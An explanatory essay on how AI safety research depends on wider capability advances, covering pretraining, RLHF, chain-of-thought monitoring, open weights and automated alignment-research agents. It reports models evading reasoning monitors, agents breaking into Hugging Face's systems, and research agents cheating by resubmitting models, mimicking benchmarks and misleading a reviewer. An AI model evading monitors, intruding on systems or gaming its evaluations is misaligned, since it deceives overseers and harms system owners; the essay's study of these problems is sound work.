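Suppose 90 per cent of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs are outdoors. A classifier can score well by looking at the background, but it will then fail on a set with the proportions reversed. The training data already included every combination of animal and background, so according to the theorem pretraining can't help. If all the training pictures show daylight and the new ones show night, pretraining may help, because night lies in a direction the training data doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't hold exactly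 for large networks, but they behaved the same way when Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures. Pretraining helped when pictures were turned upside down or given new tints. It barely helped when a tint was associated with particular categories in training but not in the new pictures.

Safety researchers still had to deal with biased data themselves, but pretraining made the job smaller. To train a hair-colour classifier, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the bias from a set of only 64 pictures. A pretrained model fine-tuned on those 64 was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. Nobody could have trained a good classifier from scratch on 64 pictures, and removing the bias from the whole collection might have been impractical.

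### Human feedback and the transformer

RLHF on language models also had to wait for advances that safety researchers did not make. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it was practical, because debate and the other methods he hoped to study also need such training. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people, and that first project went surprisingly well.

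Language models were the obvious next step. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In mid-2017, Christiano built a prototype with help from his colleague Alec Radford. By his account, it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

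The prototype used an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and has a memory of limited size, so information from much earlier in the text tends to get lost. Transformers were not yet available. A transformer can use earlier words directly when it processes each word, and during training it can process all the words of a passage at once, which makes it practical to learn from enormous amounts of text. Google researchers introduced the design for ordinary language processing. In work unrelated to alignment, Radford then introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI, in which a transformer learns to predict the next word across a large body of text before it learns any particular task.

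Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI partly to work on debate, started a larger language model team in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019, though Christiano had hoped to finish early in 2018. He later took over the team, and its next paper developed RLHF to the point where it seemed ready for use in products. RLHF was later used in products on a very large scale. The team also began simple experiments in which people needed help from AI systems with parts of a task. Christiano says RLHF makes it much easier for safety researchers to produce realistic examples of models that mislead or overpower the people judging them.

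A stronger language model probably helped because feedback can only select among things the model can write. If neither of two summaries makes sense, learning which one a reader prefers teaches the model very little. But Christiano gives no measurements for the failed prototype, and the later team was also larger and had better tools. His account fits the view that transformers and pretraining made the difference, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

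It is also an imperfect example of relying on the wider field. Radford helped with the prototype and then developed generative pretraining, so the capability came from a colleague and the safety team could work with it early. An outside group would have had to wait for OpenAI to publish the method or the model. Irving's team also built a lot of its own infrastructure for training and scaling language models while other OpenAI staff were building GPT-2. That work came closer to advancing capabilities than anything in the image experiments did.

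### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Google researchers popularised the technique in 2022 because it improved results on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. AI companies later trained models to write much longer chains, also to get better answers.

Safety researchers can also read a model's chains of thought, or have a second model read them, to find plans to cheat or get round a restriction, sometimes before the model has acted. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that this kind of monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

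Transcripts of models' reasoning also help investigators after an incident. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, led an investigation by two independent research organisations, Redwood and METR. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes him as writing that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. This is his judgement rather than a measured comparison, but it is based on a real attack.

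A chain of thought is useful as evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing, and the developers who introduced it were not trying to ensure that. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", and the evidence from 2026 supports both descriptions.

In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study by researchers from OpenAI and three universities. They gave models instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most of the models followed these instructions less than 10 per cent of the time, although they followed similar instructions about their final answers much more often. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noted the mistake and then used it four more times. OpenAI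 found the results encouraging, since a model that can't control its chain of thought will struggle to disguise it.

In September OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* adds that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. In one test, Astra wrote a shorter chain of thought when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

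These findings are compatible because they concern different things. The March study tested whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. Monitorability depends on whether a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing, and a model that writes very little may be hard to monitor even if it can't disguise its reasoning.

OpenAI said the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors came largely from tests in which staff instructed it to try. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and the risk seemed mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In its alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Monitor evasion has continued to improve, though. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra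 in some tests. thezvi concludes that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, "for now".

Written reasoning in 2026 is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. A plan to break into a server is strong evidence of a problem if it appears in a model's chain of thought, but a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well than it was a year earlier.

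### Open weights

A company that sells access to a model normally lets customers see only what the model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record what happens inside the network, train it further or remove parts of it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, gave this access as a reason for releasing its own language models in 2021. Much safety research requires a large model, and people outside the biggest companies had none whose internals they could study or change.

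Detecting unfamiliar inputs again provides a clear example. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, worked with models that included DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. They did not retrain either one. They fed it familiar inputs without labels, recorded the list of numbers (z) with which the network represents each input, and worked out the average of those lists (μ) and how they vary together (Σ). Their simpler detector then gives any new input this score:

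score = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is a squared distance from the average, adjusted for how much familiar inputs vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A new input 10 units from the average in the first direction scores 1, which is normal. An input 10 units away in the second direction scores 100, and the detector flags it.

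Barkley and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector, a small network that learns the local pattern of the familiar inputs. It has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one GPU. It adds about 5 milliseconds on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, so an operator could use it to screen each request before the model starts to answer.

With the larger version of DINOv3, the elaborate detector scored 94.3 on the same CIFAR pair on which Fort and colleagues had reached 96. They had trained their models further on labelled images and argued that this was important, but five years later a better model from the wider field had made that step almost unnecessary. As the models grew, both detectors improved and the difference between them nearly vanished. Someone who had spent those years inventing cleverer detectors for weak models would have achieved little of use today,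 which supports Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to keep a list of ideas that may work after capabilities increase. Most of the gain came from the general improvement in models, so it was not differential progress.

Other researchers have needed a model's weights in order to change it. One method in the 2026 survey compares a language model with a copy trained further on familiar text. The copy assigns a much higher probability than the original to familiar text but not to unfamiliar text, so the ratio of the two probabilities is used to flag unfamiliar text. The March study of written reasoning also used open-weight models, and found that larger ones had more control over their chains of thought.

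The objection to open weights is that everyone else gets them too. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can download the same model, train away its tendency to refuse, and run it where no company can monitor its use. The developer can't recall the model once people have copied it. Using an open-weight model in a safety experiment doesn't add to this danger, since the model is already public, but campaigning for the release of a stronger one may.

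How much safety research gains from a model's release depends on the experiment. The largest Qwen3 model for which Barkley and colleagues report a trend has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, but it was enough for their purpose. Other research needs models close to the frontier, which are the most dangerous to release. The alternative is private access, which a developer can refuse or withdraw.

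### Depending on someone else's reasons

In each of these cases, the wider field built the expensive part, and safety researchers added something smaller, such as adversarial training images, a model of human preferences, a monitor or a detector. The wider field had commercial or scientific reasons to build these capabilities, and the capabilities may change if those reasons do.

Safety researchers can probably keep relying on pretraining, since developers would lose a great deal by giving it up. They can count on readable reasoning much less, because developers have a reason to let a model write out its steps only as long as this produces good answers without using too much computing power. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, an OpenAI study attributes the loss of transparency between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra to design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power,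 as well as to growing ability. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a company that answers millions of requests has an incentive to choose the stronger model.

Astra's design shows how this can happen. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.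 Such a standard would give companies a reason to keep reasoning readable even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

Open weights carry a different risk, because a developer can decide not to publish its next model. Researchers could still experiment on the models they had already downloaded, but the systems people use would become less like those models, and results from the old models might no longer hold for the newer systems.

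This record mostly supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others improve capabilities, at least for research that could wait. The advice offers less guidance on how to keep a useful capability once it exists. The OpenAI study recommends that developers check models' actions, results and internal processes as well as their written reasoning, so that a monitor would still have something to examine if the reasoning became unreadable.

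## Can today's AI systems do safety research themselves?

In the cases so far, safety researchers used AI capabilities from the wider field but did the research themselves. By 2026 they could hand much of that research to AI agents, which can find, test and improve safety methods with little help if a program can score the results. The agents do much worse when they have to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results prove. A program can score much of capability research too, so the same agents may speed up the wider field more than they speed up safety research.

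### From test questions to whole experiments

Safety researchers first used language models for large, repetitive jobs. Testing whether a model flatters its users takes hundreds of questions, and people are slow to write them. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write and filter such questions, producing 154 sets. Human raters agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels marking which answer showed the behaviour being tested. The team also found that larger models more often repeat a user's opinion back to them, which researchers call sycophancy.

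In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2. A neuron is a small unit inside a network that responds more strongly to some words than to others. GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a record of one neuron's responses and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used the description alone to predict the neuron's responses to other text, and the researchers scored each description by how well the predictions matched. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, more than any team of people would have attempted. Most of the descriptions were poor, and only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match.

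People still designed both of those studies. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures in a language model with very little human involvement. It worked on sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. The problem imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and tried again, and the paper reports that they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors could help alignment researchers as much.

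### Ten alignment failures

The broadest test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems. Each problem had its own target model, a small open-weight model that the agents were to retrain.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else | Qwen3.5-2B |
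| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps towards an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately represents as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
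| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first wrote a survey of earlier research on the failure. Five others then spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to fix it. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, and picked a method. It described the method in a short paper before testing it, so that it couldn't make up a rationale afterwards. Then it trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. All five agents posted their code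 and scores on a shared forum and could build on one another's work.

Chen and colleagues didn't let the agents copy the behaviour of Claude or any larger model, or train on benchmark data. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code for each method and rejected any that broke these rules. The target had no stronger model to imitate, so the improvement had to come from the method. About three quarters of the methods used text the target model had written itself.

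For each failure, the agents tried to raise the target's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The evaluator worked out how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The evaluator then combined the shares from the n benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the combined score is zero. An agent therefore gained little by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

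The evaluator also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. It disqualified a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. Because this check catches only losses, a method that made the model safer and also better at mathematics would pass. The study therefore shows that the agents largely avoided damaging capabilities, but not that they avoided capability externalities.

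The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading methods that did best on this hidden benchmark and tested them further. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that draws a model into difficult situations over several turns of conversation. The Petri results are the stronger evidence because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

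The size of the improvement varied. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap on sycophancy. Removing the shared forum reduced this by about six percentage points and removing the literature survey by almost nine, while removing internet access made no visible difference. Each of these results came from a single run, so the differences may be partly chance.

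The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods after the runs, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, or wrote a misleading description to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get high scores might tamper with the scoring itself.

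In another test, closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying specifically to raise that audit score, while Anthropic's training had many other aims, so the small gap doesn't mean the two models were almost equally well aligned overall.

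Anthropic first posted the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". It is more accurate because people had already identified each failure and built tests for it.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the target model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

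The human ideas covered seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the human researchers closed 20 per cent of the gap. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents cost about 4 dollars an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid 150 dollars an hour.

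Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and the agents had many. An agent saw its score after each attempt and could change its method before the next. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points above the method's true value. A fairer comparison would give the researchers the same GPU and number of attempts as the agents, then score both sides' final choices on fresh tests.

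The 28 people also may not represent the best in the field. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at frontier companies may have more time, resources and incentive to find a strong idea. They interpret the result as supporting a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search through many methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents can choose a starting point from the literature without help. But the experiment didn't test whether they could manage without the literature. Every run began with a survey of research that people had written, and the agents relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on an approach that human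 researchers had published in 2023.

### Research that no benchmark can score

Agents have done much worse on questions that come without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

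Both questions are relevant to safety. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tabular data is receiving inputs unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with people stepping in only for a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This was better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators who gave predictions beforehand thought the agents would hit errors they could not get past. But the papers were bad enough to be clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detection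 paper scored 1.

The original authors thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and close to their own first attempts. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too soon when they failed, and settled for something less interesting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. When the other agent's early detectors failed, it concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

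The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer about fifteen times, and it never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the result.

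Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They repeated the detection project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same weaknesses, although that agent did find a realistic dataset. They plan to test some of the stronger models that AI companies have released since then.

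The two studies differ mostly in their tasks, since the main experiments in both used the same model. Chen and colleagues' agents got a numerical result after each half-hour of training and could make well over a hundred attempts. People had already decided which failures mattered, what counted as success and what counted as cheating. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to make such decisions themselves, and those were the decisions they got wrong.

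A rejected paper does little harm, but research that looks convincing and is wrong could lead a company to release a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. Alignment includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger. Jan Leike, who helped write the weak-to-strong study, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

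### Does automation speed up capabilities more?

Making one part of a job faster helps less than it might seem to, because the rest of the job still takes as long as before. If p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster AI does it, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose half of the work is automated and that half goes 10 times faster (s = 10). The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times faster.

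| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |

This is why Leike said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that very large gains would require automating 99 to 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

Now suppose that AI does 80 per cent of capability research but only 50 per cent of safety research, and does both ten times as fast as people did. A dangerous level of capability that was 36 months away at the old pace now arrives in about 10 months. Safety researchers work 1.8 times as fast as before, so in that time they do about 18 months' worth of work at the old pace, half of what they would have done without AI. Making up the difference would take about twice as many safety researchers, assuming that output grows in proportion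 to their number.

The shares in this example are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. For instance, if a model tries to hide its misbehaviour, a better test result could mean that it has become safer or better at hiding. When a model solves harder mathematics problems, it is much clearer what has improved.

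Safety research also takes longer when its results are hard to measure. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work in both fields, but in safety research people have to check each automated task, which takes a quarter as long as the task used to take. Checking then adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 of the original working time. The speed-up for safety research falls from 3.6 to about 2.1, while capability research whose results a program can score keeps the speed-up of 3.6. The two fields can therefore progress at different speeds even if AI takes over the same share of the work in each.

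Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

On the capability side, Kirgis and colleagues list several projects structured like Chen and colleagues' study. An agent changes some code, a program scores it, and the agent tries again. In one project, agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that this is missing from the 81-page document describing the new models.

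Leike, however, has argued that progress in machine learning depends mostly on computing power, so extra research labour might add less to capabilities than to alignment. He also thought that AI could be especially useful to a young field that still needs to work out its basic concepts. The forum post *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* adds that alignment may have more easy discoveries left because fewer people have looked for them. It still argues that alignment will probably be harder to automate, since capability research has clearer measures of success and brings in more money. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest where a problem needed rethinking, which is evidence against Leike's view that AI could help work out basic concepts, at least for models of mid-2026.

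How much AI agents can help with research seems to depend more on whether a program can score the work than on whether the work is called safety or capabilities. Chen and colleagues showed that some alignment research can go as fast as any benchmark-driven capability research. Some capability research is also open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on such work. The size of the imbalance therefore depends partly on which safety problems matter most. Agents can probably help a lot with familiar failures such as jailbreaks, but much less with the problem of a model that behaves well in every test while pursuing another aim.

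There is very little data to settle this. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies give agents both safety and capability tasks, compare the results, and ask staff on different teams how much AI speeds up their work. A more expensive option is to randomly assign tasks to people working with and without AI.

### Is building a research agent capability work?

OpenAI made automated research its alignment plan in 2022, when Leike led its alignment team. It planned to build an AI system that does alignment research better than people can, and use it to align more capable successors. In 2023 OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, aiming to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027.

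Critics replied that an assistant good enough to do alignment research would be good at AI research in general. In a comment on Rob's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, a forum post inviting criticism of the plan, one reader wrote that the plan could work only if one of three things were true: the assistants could help only with alignment, OpenAI could restrict them to alignment, or there would be enough time for alignment research even with everyone using them for everything. The reader thought all three were false, and added that if the third were true, people could presumably solve alignment without the assistants.

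Another post, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, adds that an aligned system is probably harder to build than an unaligned one, so the same assistant would likely help the builders of unaligned systems more. It also rejects Leike's reply that AI research assistants are coming anyway. It agrees that safety researchers should use these assistants if they already exist, but questions whether this justifies the harm from building them.

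Leike also argued that automation would make it easier to favour safety, because a team can ask for more computing power more easily than it can ask colleagues to stop work they are excited about. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* responds that somebody would still have to ask those colleagues to stop if capabilities got too far ahead. Several readers took Leike's remark as a sign that OpenAI's alignment team had little influence over the rest of the company. One thought the plan might still make sense for a team in that position, because it would let OpenAI quickly do much more alignment research if its leaders later changed their minds.

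Much of the dispute is about whether people can recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that evaluating research is easier than producing it. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts this but says that evaluation is still hard, since experts disagree about whether even well-known work such as RLHF has helped. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study give Leike some support, because they found flaws that the agents writing the papers could not fix. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay, suggests using agents on experimental work first, including tests of better ways to evaluate research. If this made evaluation easier, people could safely ask more of the agents.

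Whether building such an agent creates a capability externality depends on what its builders do. Chen and colleagues used an existing model, Claude, without training it to be a better researcher. But they also built and published a system of surveys, forums and automatic scoring around it, and little in that system is specific to safety. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks and use it to search for capability improvements. However, the wider field already had similar systems, so publishing another probably did little to advance capabilities.

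Some of Chen and colleagues' proposals for future work would carry more risk. One is to train a model to predict whether an experiment will succeed, so that agents waste less time on slow experiments. Such a model would be just as useful to capability researchers. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' proposal to turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test for it would mostly help people who want to find failures.

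Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study is harder to classify. It is meant to prepare for supervising superhuman systems, but a better way to train a strong model with weak supervision could also make models more capable. Kirgis and colleagues list it among projects in which AI improves AI, alongside the work on faster training.

A company can also try to control who uses a model's research ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited what its model Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. This is close to the critics' second condition, that a developer restrict what its assistants may work on. The limit also kept the researchers from testing Anthropic's strongest model, and they were still seeking access when they published.

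## Did RLHF make AI more capable or only safer?

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF as a step towards aligning powerful AI, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF made language models much more useful, mostly by drawing out abilities they already had. Critics say this usefulness attracted money and competitors, and so sped up the field. The size of that effect depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how soon others would have found an equally good method.

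### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. By 2017 it worked well for games, where a program can keep score, but nobody could write a formula to score how well a robot scrambles an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used that example to explain a safety problem called reward hacking, in which a system trained on a rough formula for a task may earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Instead of writing a formula, they showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a reward to the answers. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

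Christiano expected the simplest plausible alignment strategies to work in a similar way, with people rating a model's actions and training it towards the highly rated ones. He also expected problems, because the consequences of actions are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until nobody could correct it. He wanted a working basic version so that researchers could study those problems and test fixes.

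After a failed prototype in 2017 and several smaller projects, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the team turned it into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

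1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses that the contractors preferred.
4. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

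The reward model turns a difference between two scores into a prediction about people:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent with a lead of one point, and 88 per cent with a lead of two. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Each ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairs for training.

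The scores are only an approximation of what people like, and a language model that chases them too hard may find strange text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model being trained gives a response, p_old is the probability the supervised model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 3, β is 0.2, and p_new is 100 times p_old. The penalty is 0.2 × ln 100 ≈ 0.92, which leaves a reward of 2.08. The model therefore makes large changes only where they bring a large gain in score.

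### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. When GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples, the figure fell to 71 per cent. Contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

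| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising a given text | 21% of responses, against 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to misleading questions | About twice as often |
| Toxic text when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text with no such instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text when told to be toxic | Much more |
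| Social bias | No improvement |
| Reading comprehension and translation tests | Somewhat worse |

InstructGPT became more truthful, but its other gains were mostly in doing what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues considered its compliance with harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation. They had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when ranking responses for training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

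The last row of the table shows an alignment tax, a loss of ability from making a model better aligned. Mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training removed most of the loss, and InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on one test of common sense. Ouyang and colleagues wanted this tax to be low because developers might otherwise prefer more capable but unaligned models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika worried that training models on human preferences also makes them more capable. When people compare answers to a mathematics problem, they usually choose the correct one, so a model trained on their choices learns to be correct. In their words, "users prefer smarter models". They thought this applied to much of the work that companies described as teaching language models "human values". They suggested teaching models about things people have long valued, such as friendship and knowledge, rather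 than which response to a task people like best.

The InstructGPT results give only limited support to the idea that RLHF made models smarter. If RLHF had greatly improved their knowledge or reasoning, scores on the public tests should have risen. GPT-3 could already answer questions about a short computer program about half the time, and InstructGPT answered them more reliably. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from an online course, similarly attributes knowledge, fluency and broad abilities to pretraining, and the question-and-answer format to instruction tuning.

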